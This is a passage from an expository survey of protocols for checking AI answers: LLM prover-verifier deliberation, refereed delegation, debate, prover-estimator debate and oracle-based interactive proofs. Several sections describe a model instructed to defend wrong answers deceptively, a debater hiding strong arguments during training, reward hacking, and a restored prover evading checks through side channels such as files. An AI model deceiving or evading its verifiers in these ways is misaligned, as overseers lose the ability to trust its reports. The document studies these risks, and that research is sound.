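### Questioning language models as they are

Two studies from 2026 tested what happens when one language model questions another without any special training. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) call their method prover–verifier deliberation. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. The prover can defend the claim or change its answer. The conversation ends after at most twelve verifier turns. The researchers treat an answer as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it.

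Sedoc and colleagues state that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs don't transfer to this setting. The prover may defend a wrong answer persuasively, and the verifier may overlook the error. They therefore measured how often accepted answers were right. The table shows their results for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and for 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions:

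| Questions | Prover and verifier | Share accepted unchanged | Accuracy of those answers | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
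| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

Acceptance was clearly informative for some pairs. But even the best result leaves about one wrong answer in forty, while an interactive proof can easily get that down to one in a million. In the last row, the answers that Haiku accepted were less accurate than the others. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all.

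In one comparison, asking the same model several times worked at least as well. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer to a GPQA question eight times in a row, which happened for 72% of the questions, it was right 91.5% of the time. Deliberation with Haiku used about three model calls per question instead of eight, but its accepted answers were less accurate. The two methods' mistakes only partly overlapped. When the verifier had stricter instructions, both methods accepted the same answer on 54% of the questions, and 96.3% of those answers were right.

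In September, the same researchers worked out what it would take to give such conversations a guarantee. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a person who questions a language model and may make mistakes when checking its replies. Let q be the largest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person performs correctly, and let c be the smallest chance that they do perform it correctly. A false claim then passes the check with probability at most

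1 − c(1 − q).

The person multiplies these bounds for all the checks the claim has passed and accepts once the product is at most δ. They reject the claim if any check fails. The chance of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, whatever strategy the prover uses.

For example, Zhang and colleagues calculate what happens when a person applies a version of Freivalds' check with q = ½ five times to a claimed matrix product. Under their assumptions about how reliably people and models do their part, a false claim has at most a 3.3% chance of passing, and a true claim has at least a 91% chance. The person would need 21 checks to guarantee that a false claim's chance of passing is below one in a million. The guaranteed minimum chance of accepting a true claim would then fall to about 68%, even if the person stayed equally reliable throughout.

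The guarantee depends on knowing q, the chance that a false claim survives a check, but nobody knows it for most questions in an ordinary conversation, such as "How does the second step follow from the first?" When a verifier checks random items from a complete list of requirements, q is known but can be close to 1. For a conference schedule that fails one of its 100 requirements, Zhang and colleagues find that a person who checks one requirement at random each time, and performs 90% of the checks correctly, needs more than 300 passed checks to reduce the error to 5%.

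The language models in their experiments didn't use checks with known bounds, so the theorem doesn't apply to those results. To test what happens when the prover deliberately defends a wrong answer, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to the 198 GPQA questions and told it to argue for a different option. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 cases. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that its defence should be convincing, Haiku accepted 18 wrong answers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experiment tested only two ways of deceiving the verifier, so it gives little evidence about what a prover trained to deceive could achieve.

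Honest mistakes may be harder for the verifier to catch than deliberate ones. In ordinary GPQA runs with the same pair of models, Haiku accepted 7 of the 47 wrong answers that Sonnet first gave, or 15%, compared with 6% and 9% in the deception tests. The numbers are small, and the questions differ in difficulty. Sonnet's honest mistakes fall on questions that are difficult for it, and many of them are likely to be difficult for Haiku too.

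Repeating an interactive proof makes errors rarer, but repeating one of these conversations would probably help much less. A language model that accepts a wrong answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge will often accept it again. These errors, like human mistakes, are probably learnable, which makes them worse for testing probes than random errors.

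## What do two provers who contradict each other add?

When two provers contradict each other about a long computation, a verifier can decide who is right by checking a single step, because the honest prover can show where the other went wrong. The verifier needs neither polynomials nor random numbers. But the label depends on one prover being honest and able to find the error.

### Halving the dispute

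Suppose researchers hire two workers to run the same million-step program, and the workers report different outputs. The researchers ask both for the machine's state after step 500,000. If the states match, the researchers look for the error in the second half of the run, and otherwise in the first half. They keep halving the disputed stretch, and after 20 rounds a single step remains. The workers agree on the state before that step and disagree on the state after it, so the researchers carry out the step themselves.

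For a small example, take a program that starts from 2 and repeatedly squares its number and adds 1, modulo 101. After eight steps the workers disagree:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 2 | 5 | 26 | 71 | 93 | 65 | 85 | 55 | 97 |
| Worker B | 2 | 5 | 26 | 71 | 93 | 65 | 86 | 24 | 72 |

The researchers ask for only three states. They first ask for the state after step 4, and both workers answer 93. They then ask about step 6, where worker A answers 85 and the other worker answers 86. Finally, they ask about step 5, and both workers answer 65. The researchers then calculate step 6 themselves from that agreed value. 65² + 1 = 4,226, which leaves the remainder 85, so worker A is right.

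Worker B gains nothing by inventing other states during the questioning. The disputed stretch always begins with a state that both workers accept and ends with one they disagree about. Some step in between must turn an accepted state into a disputed one, and the honest worker is right about that step. Random checks of the steps would probably miss a single error, but comparing the two workers' logs finds it.

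*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) credits this method, which theorists call refereed delegation, to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum. If the state is small, the workers can send it in full, and the honest worker is certain to win against any opponent. If the state takes up gigabytes, they send its hash instead, and the guarantee then depends on the hash function. Apart from disputes, the method takes only as much computation as running the program twice, which is far less than a spot-checkable proof takes.

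But if both workers return the same wrong output, there is no dispute to settle. Adding workers helps, because a single honest one is enough. If all of them are dishonest, though, the method exposes all but one and accepts that one's false answer. Arun and colleagues therefore want workers who are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, as workers renting machines in the same data centre might.

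### Disputes about neural networks

Neural networks complicate refereed delegation because two honest workers can get different results if their graphics chips add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. Arun and colleagues avoid this with a library that fixes the order of the additions. On a powerful A100 chip with 40 GB of memory, the library increased the running time of a one-billion-parameter Llama model by 58% when producing output and by 67% during training. On a smaller chip, the increases were 218% and 374%.

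Their system first finds the training step where the workers diverge, and then the operation within that step, such as one matrix product. The referee needs about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. If the workers save 20 checkpoints at each level of the search, each repeats less than 6% of the training during a dispute. Arun and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes less than ten times as much computation as the original, while cryptographic proofs for neural networks take at least 10,000 times as much as the original.

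*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) allows small rounding differences instead. A worker publishes a hash of the result, and anyone can challenge it within a set period. The scheme slowed ordinary runs of a language model with 8 billion parameters by 0.3%. On the four networks tested, a dispute took 11 to 13 halvings, and the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of a single run of the network.

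The tolerance makes the final check less certain. The referee can use a mathematical bound on the rounding error, but it is loose, and attacks that exploited it changed the language model's output in up to 2.4% of attempts. A committee can instead repeat the operation and vote, using much tighter limits that Yao and colleagues measured on four types of chip. None of the attacks they tried beat those limits, though others might, and the committee needs an honest majority. To get a trusted label, researchers should fix the order of operations or use whole numbers. They should also run every computation twice, because TAO accepts any result that nobody challenges or audits.

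### Playing out "for all" and "there exists"

In refereed delegation, the honest worker has carried out the whole computation. Debate extends refereed delegation to questions whose full computation or proof is too long to write down. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Suppose two provers disagree about whether White can force a win from a given chess position. The claimant, who says White can, plays White, and the challenger plays Black. If the claim is true, a perfect claimant wins whatever the challenger does, and if it is false, a perfect challenger can prevent the win. With twenty moves on each side, the verifier reads one game of forty moves instead of every possible line of play. The same method works for logical formulas. The claimant chooses a value at each "there exists", the challenger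 chooses one at each "for all", and the verifier evaluates the formula once at the end.

Repeatedly halving a computation gives a debate for every question in PSPACE. A program with 300 bits of memory can run for almost 2^300 steps before it repeats a state, which is too many for anyone to record. But the claimant can name the state halfway through, and the challenger can choose which half to dispute. After 300 rounds, only one step remains to be checked. Debates of polynomial length can settle only questions in PSPACE, for the same reason as with interactive proofs, so they settle exactly the questions in PSPACE.

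Interactive proofs reach the same class with one prover, but the verifier has to ask random questions. With a second prover who contradicts the first, the verifier doesn't need randomness. It also doesn't have to turn the original question into a polynomial, which matters when part of that question depends on human judgement.

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination to extend debate to NEXP, whose certificates can be exponentially long. The claimant says it has such a certificate, and the challenger names a rule that the certificate breaks. The verifier then asks separate copies of the claimant for the entries involved. A copy that hasn't seen the debate can't adapt its answer to the disputed rule. Researchers can create such copies of a language model by starting new sessions.

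### How little the verifier has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how many bits the verifier has to read. They call the smallest sufficient number for a yes-or-no question its debate query complexity, or DQC. Suppose a circuit with 2^20 gates, or about a million, computes the answer:

1. The claimant writes down the output of every gate.
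2. The challenger accepts this or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs.
3. The verifier reads the gate's number, which takes 20 bits, and then the three bits that the claimant wrote for the gate and its inputs.

The verifier therefore reads 23 bits. In general,

DQC ≤ log(size) + 3,

where size is the number of gates and the logarithm is to base 2.

The same trick shortens any debate with an efficient verifier. Instead of carrying out its final check, the verifier lets the claimant write out the check gate by gate and lets the challenger point to an error. This leads to the main theorem:

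PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

Here f is a yes-or-no question about an n-bit input. The suffix "/poly" means that the program may use extra information of polynomial length, which can depend on n but not on the particular input.

A verifier cannot read many fewer than log n bits. If it reads ℓ bits, choosing each position in light of the previous answers, it can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions. It therefore needs to read at least 20 bits if the answer depends on all of a million input bits. Random choices could reduce this by at most about three bits. If the final check needs n³ gates, the upper bound for a million-bit input is 63 bits. This is still very little, but it means the paper's conclusion is too optimistic in claiming that around 20 bits are enough for an input of that size, however complex the problem.

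The verifier can also work with very little memory. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) describes the computation as a machine with several reading heads that move over the question. The claimant reports what every head reads, while the verifier secretly follows one of them. If the claimant lies and the verifier misses it, the challenger can concede the round and start another. With four heads, 104 rounds and a total of 208 coin tosses reduce the error to one in a million, however long the question is. Gezer proves that such a verifier exists for every question in P and every permitted error above zero.

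### When the honest prover is the weaker player

These guarantees require the prover with the right answer to play its best strategy. In refereed delegation, it only has to run the program honestly, but in the chess debate it has to play perfectly. If a single mistake loses the game, a prover that finds the right move 99% of the time has only an 82% chance of getting through twenty moves.

The hand-set network for king and rook against king illustrates how badly a weak opponent can distort the labels. Suppose researchers had used debate to test the claim "this network can always checkmate from here", with the defender that lost from 61.79% of positions as the challenger. Since the network could force mate from only 8.66%, about 86% of the claims they accepted would have been false. Repeating the games wouldn't have helped if the defender kept making the same mistakes.

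Researchers could use two copies of the same model, which would be equally able but share blind spots. If neither copy sees the refutation of a false claim, the claim stands. Training can also fail to bring out a model's best arguments. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider a debater that avoids certain strong counterarguments during training so that training doesn't reinforce them. They want evidence that this isn't happening, but say that nobody yet knows how to obtain it reliably. They don't think anyone can currently use debate to make a strong case that an AI system is safe.

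A different protocol can reduce the computing power the honest prover needs. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest prover needs only on the order of T log T steps to defend a computation of T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The verifier's time grows with the program's memory times log T, but with cross-examination it does not depend on the memory.

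For deterministic computations, the error is zero as long as one prover follows the protocol. The tradeoff is that doubly-efficient debate covers only computations of polynomial length and claims with a polynomial-length argument that someone could check step by step, rather than all of PSPACE. The prover also has to write out the whole argument. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works, even though the verifier reads only the disputed part.

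### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

To avoid writing everything out, the claimant can divide its claim into subclaims and let the challenger choose one. They repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for the verifier to judge.

For example, the claimant might falsely say that 8,051 is prime. The claimant splits the numbers from 2 to 8,050 into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. The challenger picks the range that contains 83. After a few more rounds only 83 is left, and the verifier divides 8,051 by it, finds no remainder and rejects the claim.

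If 8,051 is replaced with a 600-digit product of two large primes, both provers can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but neither can find a factor. The challenger knows that at least one range contains a factor but has to guess which. If it guesses wrong, the claimant has only a true subclaim left to defend and wins the debate even though its original claim is false. This is an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither side can find. In this example the verifier could run the fast test itself, but many questions have no such test.

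In 2020, Barnes described experiments with human debaters in which obfuscated arguments came up. These arguments don't affect refereed delegation, because the honest worker has every intermediate state and so never has to guess.

### Estimating instead of objecting

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the challenger's task. It no longer has to find the flaw and only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true:

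1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. The prover divides the question into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The prover says whether the estimator's previous probability was too high, too low or about right, and picks a subclaim for the next round.
5. In the last round, a person judges the small claim that remains.

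In each round, the prover's reward is proportional to the estimator's error if the prover correctly named the direction of that error. Rewards are larger in later rounds, so an honest prover can make up for earlier losses when the person judges the last claim.

In the example with the large number, suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each range a 10% chance. The range the prover picks very probably contains no factor, so the estimate is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If the prover divides that range into ten again, the error falls to about one percentage point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

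But an honest prover can also lose, because the estimator can defeat a delicate argument by assigning slightly too low a probability to many of its subclaims. The protocol therefore needs a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

Suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. At least a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong for the claim to fail. If each has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most 4ε, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. In a 300-step proof where any wrong step overturns the conclusion, ρ is 300.

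Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- An honest prover wins against any estimator if it has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim.
- An estimator with enough computing power can keep a dishonest prover from profiting on average, even if the argument is unstable.

An unstable argument therefore leaves the verifier without a useful answer but doesn't make it accept a false one. If training also reaches an equilibrium and very few questions lack a suitable argument, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5δ of the questions correctly, where δ is a chosen tolerance. With δ = 1%, up to 5% of the labels could still be wrong, and we can't tell which from the theorem. This guarantee is much weaker than a soundness error of one in a million for each label.

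The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. The bound on its work contains the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 10 billion for ten. Long deterministic computations are another poor fit. If the prover divides a million-step log into halves, both halves must be right, so ρ is 2 at each of 20 levels, and the honest prover's guaranteed reward falls to 1/2^21. The estimator must be at least that precise, and its work grows with the square of the precision, so it needs more than 4 trillion operations, while running the program takes a million steps.

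The protocol is more promising for questions that draw on many independent pieces of evidence. Even there, the UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, warns that most practical computations contain at least one unstable point. For example, a debater might begin by restating the question, and a mistake in that step could ruin everything that follows.

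The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the current authors found and fixed the mistake, and the revision appeared in July 2026.

### Debates compared with known answers

When researchers already know the answer to a question, they can measure how often a debate leads to the right verdict. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate has generally made human and AI judges more accurate, except in experiments with fewer rounds or where the debaters had a smaller information advantage over the judge.

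*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied debate as a source of training rewards, with another AI model as the judge. One debater gave an answer. In some versions a second debater criticised it, and in some of those the first debater replied. With a deliberately weakened judge, the verdicts stayed most reliable during training when the debate included both the criticism and the reply, and least reliable when it included neither. The trained model's accuracy on separate test problems followed the same order. With the standard judge, adding the reply did not help. Training with the weakened judge and the full exchange led to almost the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and the criticism alone.

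These results suggest that a second prover can partly compensate for a weak judge. But they also mean that debate verdicts can become more or less reliable as the debaters learn, so an error rate measured before training may not hold afterwards. As with trained verifiers, the evidence covers only the arguments the debaters found.

Most simple debates assume that one of two answers is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) dropped this assumption by having the judge rate each debater separately. In one published transcript, the judge rejected both answers with 95% confidence. Being able to reject both is important for trusted labels because a judge who must choose between two wrong answers always produces a wrong label.

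In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two debaters defended opposing statements for three rounds and weren't allowed to concede. If exactly one statement is true, this rule guarantees that someone argues for it, but not that they argue well. The main finding, stated in the title, is a reason not to replace human judges with weaker models. But if people judge, the labels record what people believe after a debate, so a human simulator that imitates well-informed people could match those labels.

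## What if part of the question rests on human judgement or on data?

An untrusted prover can establish an answer that rests partly on human judgements if a few wrong judgements wouldn't change it. If one wrong judgement could change the answer, a verifier facing one prover generally has to check nearly all the judgements.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a language model that drafts a long legal contract. Having a lawyer read the whole contract to produce one label is expensive. A prover could instead report what the lawyer would say about each clause, and the verifier would ask the lawyer about only a few clauses. Theorists call the lawyer an oracle, a source that answers questions but whose inner workings nobody can inspect. A database or the web can also be an oracle.

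### Why sum-check cannot consult a person

At the end of sum-check, the verifier evaluates the formula at random numbers such as 5, 7 and 10. This step requires a formula, and nobody has one for a lawyer's judgement.

Suppose a clause comes in four versions. The variable x1 is 1 if the clause gives a long notice period, x2 is 1 if it limits liability, and the lawyer calls the clause fair unless both are 0. The polynomial that matches these four judgements, with degree at most one in each variable, is

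x1 + x2 − x1x2.

If the verifier has drawn the numbers 6 and 10, it needs the polynomial's value at x1 = 6 and x2 = 10, which is −44, or 57 modulo 101. The lawyer can't supply this value, because a lawyer can only judge whether a clause is fair or unfair, and no clause has those values of x1 and x2.

The verifier would need all four of the lawyer's judgements to calculate the 57. If the lawyer objected to the version with both features, the value would be 98 instead. With 30 yes-or-no features, there would be about a billion versions to ask about. The prover could state the value, but the verifier could not check it. Debate avoids this problem because its verifier asks only about real clauses.

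### Results that hold with any oracle

A result relativises if it still holds when the prover and verifier can both consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, but the corresponding result for debate does. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute therefore proposed in 2025 that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Papers by Chen and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues both start from this claim.

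The team calls its rule a heuristic and accepts that someone may find a useful application that breaks it. The team would welcome this, because methods that don't relativise are often stronger. The rule also applies only where something like a person does the verifying. If the verifier is a program with an exact definition of a right answer, as when a network proved its greatest common divisors correct, other techniques are available. A method that relativises is also not necessarily good enough, because an oracle that both sides can consult represents the limits of human intuition but not the limits of the AI's intuition.

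Labels about formulas, chess endings and the airlock controller involve no human judgement, so the heuristic is not an objection to them. The heuristic matters when researchers want labels for questions that no program can fully define.

### Why no protocol covers every case

A random oracle answers each yes-or-no question with a coin toss and repeats its answer if asked again. Consider a program that asks such an oracle whether each of 1,000 clauses is fair, then reports whether the number of "fair" answers is odd. A prover who changes one answer reverses the result, but a verifier who checks 100 answers has only a 10% chance of finding the change. The verifier has no better check, because the other 999 answers contain no information about the changed one.

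An argument is succinct if checking it takes much less work than the computation itself. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (ROM stands for "random oracle model"), Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved that no succinct argument can cover all computations that consult a random oracle. This remains true if the two sides exchange many messages, and even if soundness only has to hold against provers with limited computing power. Barbara and colleagues contrast this with some other kinds of oracle, for which researchers have built such arguments.

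A lawyer tends to judge similar clauses similarly, unlike a random oracle, whose answers follow no pattern. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every oracle and every computation, but methods that work only for certain oracles or certain computations may still be possible.

### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes its output. They consider this a natural condition for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a verdict that a few mistakes could overturn wouldn't mean much. They also suggest making tasks more robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

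Suppose a contract has 2,000 clauses, and the question is whether the lawyer would call at least 75% of them fair. The prover sends a list judging every clause. To leave a margin, the verifier accepts "yes" only if at least 80% of the clauses are marked fair on the list. If the list meets that threshold but the lawyer would call fewer than 75% of the clauses fair, more than 5% of the judgements on the list must be false.

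The verifier now picks clauses at random, asks the lawyer about each, and rejects the claim if any answer differs from the list. As with the earlier spot checks, the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the length of the list. The verifier needs 59 checks to catch a false claim with at least 95% probability, because 0.95^59 is below 5%. To bring the chance of missing a false claim below one in a million, it needs 270 checks. At two minutes per clause, those 270 checks take the lawyer nine hours, compared with 67 hours for the whole contract.

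The verifier could also estimate the share of fair clauses without a prover, but it would then have to distinguish 75% from 80%. By Hoeffding's inequality, keeping the chance of error to one in a million would take about 11,000 judgements, more than the contract has clauses. The number of judgements grows roughly as 1/ε for checking a list and as 1/ε² for estimating.

An honest prover has to know the lawyer's judgements very well. In the theory, it can consult the oracle as often as it likes. An AI that instead predicts the lawyer with 99% accuracy would pass 270 checks only 7% of the time, because occasional mistakes add up, as they do in sum-check. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but would then need more checks for the same soundness.

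In this example anyone can count the judgements on the list. If a program processes them in millions of further steps, the verifier also needs proof that the list leads to the claimed verdict. When no question depends on an earlier answer, the protocol works as follows:

1. The prover puts all the questions to the oracle and works out the verdict. It then proves interactively that its list of questions and answers leads to this verdict. At the end of this proof, the verifier names a few entries that it wants to read.
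2. The prover sends those entries. The verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and compares the answers.
3. The prover shows, with the layer-by-layer proof for circuits, that these are the questions the program really asks.

Step 1 uses an interactive proof of proximity with statistical soundness, in which the verifier reads only a few places in a long input. Such a proof is guaranteed to catch an input only if it is far from every acceptable one. This is enough for robust computations, because if the verdict is wrong, the true list differs from every list that would support that verdict in more than a fraction ε of its entries.

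For a soundness error of 2^(−σ), the verifier consults the oracle on the order of σ/ε times. Its own computing time grows partly with εℓ, where ℓ is the total number of questions. A computation that tolerates 5% wrong answers also tolerates 0.1%, so researchers can choose a smaller ε to reduce computing time, but the verifier must then consult the oracle more often. For a million questions, ε = 5% gives 1/ε = 20 and εℓ = 50,000, while ε = 0.1% gives 1,000 for both. If the oracle is a lawyer, researchers would presumably choose the larger ε and accept the extra computing.

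### When one question depends on the last answer

Some judgements determine what to ask next. If the lawyer finds clause 12 ambiguous, the program's next question may be which reading a court would adopt, followed by a question about clause 40 under that reading. If the answer about clause 12 is false, these later questions may be the wrong ones, even if they are answered truthfully.

Chen and colleagues sort the questions into levels, so that each question depends only on the contract and on answers at earlier levels. Their adapted definition of robustness lets someone change some answers at level 1, work out which questions then follow at level 2, change some of those answers, and so on. The computation is ε-robust if the verdict stays the same whenever these changes affect at most a share ε of all answers.

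The verifier works backwards from the verdict. It first has the prover show that the complete list leads to the verdict, and receives a few entries from each level. It then has the prover show that the questions it received from the last level follow from the answers at earlier levels, which gives it a few more entries from those levels to check. It continues until only questions that depend directly on the contract remain. It also asks the oracle every question it receives.

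The prover must not be able to change its list during the proof. Many lists are close to the true one, and a dishonest prover could justify one entry with one of them and the next entry with another. The prover therefore has to send a checksum for each level at the start. The checksum is a short set of numbers calculated from the list, and two different lists that are both close to the true one never have the same checksum.

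If the prover can change at most one entry, two numbers are enough: the sum of the entries, and the sum of each entry times its position. Two lists that each differ from the true one in a single place differ from each other in at most two places. Call these differences a at position i and b at position j. If the checksums match, then

a + b = 0 and ia + jb = 0.

So a(i − j) = 0. Since the positions are different, a and b are both zero and the two lists are the same. In general, the checksum needs two numbers for each change it has to allow for.

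More levels mean more work for the lawyer. Ignoring smaller terms, the bound on the number of oracle questions is 5.5 times as high for three levels as for one, and 29 times as high for ten.

Another version of the protocol avoids this increase with a hash commitment. The prover commits to its whole list, gives a succinct argument that the list leads to the verdict, and reveals 2/ε entries that the verifier picks at random. For ε = 5%, that is 40 entries, and the chance that all of them miss the false answers is below 13%, however many levels there are. Repetition can reduce that chance further. But the soundness is only computational, so a very strong AI might break it.

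### Oracles that are polynomials

The other restriction concerns the oracle. If a low-degree polynomial describes all its answers, and the verifier can ask for the polynomial's value at any number, then one question to the oracle is enough. The computation doesn't have to be robust. Chen and colleagues describe the following protocol:

1. The prover commits to two polynomials. The value of G at i is the program's i-th question, and the value of F at i is the answer.
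2. It gives a succinct argument that the program reaches the claimed verdict with these questions and answers.
3. The verifier picks a random number u, and the prover reveals G(u) and F(u).
4. The verifier asks the oracle about G(u) and checks that the answer is F(u).

If even one answer is false, F differs from the polynomial that gives the oracle's true answers. Suppose the program asks a million questions and the oracle's polynomial has degree 20. The two polynomials then have degree at most 20 million, so they agree at at most 20 million points. If the verifier chooses from 2^128 numbers, it misses the false answer with probability less than one in 10^30. As in the other version with commitments, the guarantee holds only if the prover can't break the cryptography.

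Any database can be turned into such an oracle. A table with a million yes-or-no entries becomes a polynomial in 20 variables, much as the four judgements about the clause became one in two variables. But someone trustworthy normally has to go through the whole table to calculate the polynomial's value at a random point. The method therefore suits a database whose owner is honest and willing to do this, because one pass can then replace a million look-ups. It doesn't work for a lawyer's judgements, because a lawyer can't answer questions about numbers like 6 and 10.

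Chen and colleagues see this protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. Researchers might then train a polynomial to imitate the lawyer and use it as the oracle. The proof would establish only what follows from the polynomial's answers, so the researchers would need separate evidence that those answers match the lawyer's.

### Returning the prover to a saved state

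The researchers may control the prover's machine, which cryptographers usually can't do. They can save the complete state of an AI model and restore it later. Guan and colleagues use this to obtain statistical soundness more efficiently.

The prover records the oracle's answers and the result of every step of the program. It encodes this record so that a single error affects many entries, and keeps the encoded record in its memory. The verifier then saves the prover's state. To read each entry, the verifier restores the saved state and asks for that entry alone.

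This prevents the prover from adapting its answers to the verifier's other questions, because it has no memory of them after each restoration. Its reply can depend only on the saved state, which must include any random numbers it uses, and the current question. The saved state therefore determines a reply for every possible entry before the verifier asks for any of them, just as a written proof would. In the earlier spot check, a prover could have cheated by inventing three values that satisfy an equation, but a restored prover has to give each value without knowing which others the verifier has requested.

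The guarantee fails if the prover can store information outside the saved state. For example, if it can write to a file or send a message to another program, it could record the first question, read this note after the restoration, and choose a matching answer to the second. Researchers would have to block all such channels. If another company runs the model, researchers can't be sure that the model has returned to the earlier state.

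The number of levels no longer affects how often the verifier consults the oracle, because the encoded record contains every question and its answer. For ε = 5%, one run of the theoretical protocol uses 36 oracle questions and has a soundness error of at most one third. Thirteen runs use 468 questions and bring the error below one in a million.

### Seventy-six questions instead of 67 million

Guan and colleagues timed their protocol on majority votes from an experiment with MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small network that predicted the digit from six pixels of an image. It was right for 59.4% of random choices of six pixels. The computation queried it on many such choices from the same image and reported whether more than half of the predictions were a particular digit.

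The computations contained from 2^8 (256) to 2^26 (about 67 million) questions. The verifier typically asked about 76 questions, and the median stayed between 74 and 80 at every size. The soundness error was 2^(−40), or about one in a trillion. The largest computations consulted the oracle 840,000 times as often as the verifier did.

The verifier's number hardly changed because the robustness hardly changed. In the median case, a prover could change 30% to 32% of the answers without affecting the result. If 31% of the answers are false, the probability that 77 random checks all miss them is less than 2^(−41).

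Robustness was this high partly because of how the researchers chose the images. They went through the test set in order and kept the first 50 images for which the smallest computation accepted the right digit and tolerated at least one eighth of the answers being wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many ordinary questions are robust enough.

Guan and colleagues also point out that the verifier didn't need a prover, because the majority was so clear that the verifier could have estimated the result itself from about as many random questions. The protocol becomes necessary when the program processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the tested computations did neither. The experiment also didn't count the work of saving and restoring the prover, although restoring a large model means copying its whole state.

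### One hidden flaw

Many important verdicts are not robust. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 2,000 of its clauses are, and one clause transfers ownership of the company. The prover has to lie about only that clause, and random checks will probably miss the lie, just as they would miss a single wrong step in a long log. A verifier that makes 59 checks has a 3% chance of finding it.

The examples that motivate this research are often of this type. Chen and colleagues want to verify that every passage of the contract is correct. Guan and colleagues imagine a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports which laws the company has broken. The answer could depend on a single email. An overseer who wants to know whether a plan would disable the cameras may face the same difficulty, because one step out of thousands could disable them.

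Asking several people about each clause reduces honest mistakes but doesn't solve this, because the verdict still depends on the one bad clause. If three lawyers judge each clause and the majority decides, the prover has to falsify two answers out of 6,000 instead of one out of 2,000, which is an even smaller share.

Encoding doesn't help either, even though it makes a single wrong step in a program easy to find. The verifier would have to compare the prover's encoded list with an encoding of the lawyer's true judgements. It can't get that encoding without asking the lawyer about every clause, which is also why it couldn't get the 57.

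"Unacceptable" is much easier to prove than "acceptable", because a bad clause is a short certificate that the lawyer can confirm in two minutes. To check a claim of "acceptable", the verifier needs a second prover who can find any bad clause.

Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks meet their robustness condition. They also assume that the verifier has a description of the computation, including which judgements to collect and how to combine them. For the contract, that description could be a checklist, but nobody could write such a description for many questions about an AI's plans.

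Even when the method works, the label is what the lawyer would have concluded after judging every clause, so a human simulator that imitates a patient lawyer will give the same answer.

### Claims about data and learned models

Some questions concern data instead of judgements. An AI might claim that a huge data set has a certain property, and researchers may want to confirm this without reading all of it. Interactive proofs of proximity can help here too. The best known protocol, by Rothblum and Rothblum, applies to any property that a circuit with S gates and D layers can test, if the circuit has a regular structure. As Chen and colleagues state the theorem, for a data set of m bits and a soundness error of 2^(−σ),

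- the verifier reads O(σ/ε) places in the data, and
- the two sides exchange O(σ · ε · m · D · polylog(S)) bits, where polylog(S) means a fixed power of log S.

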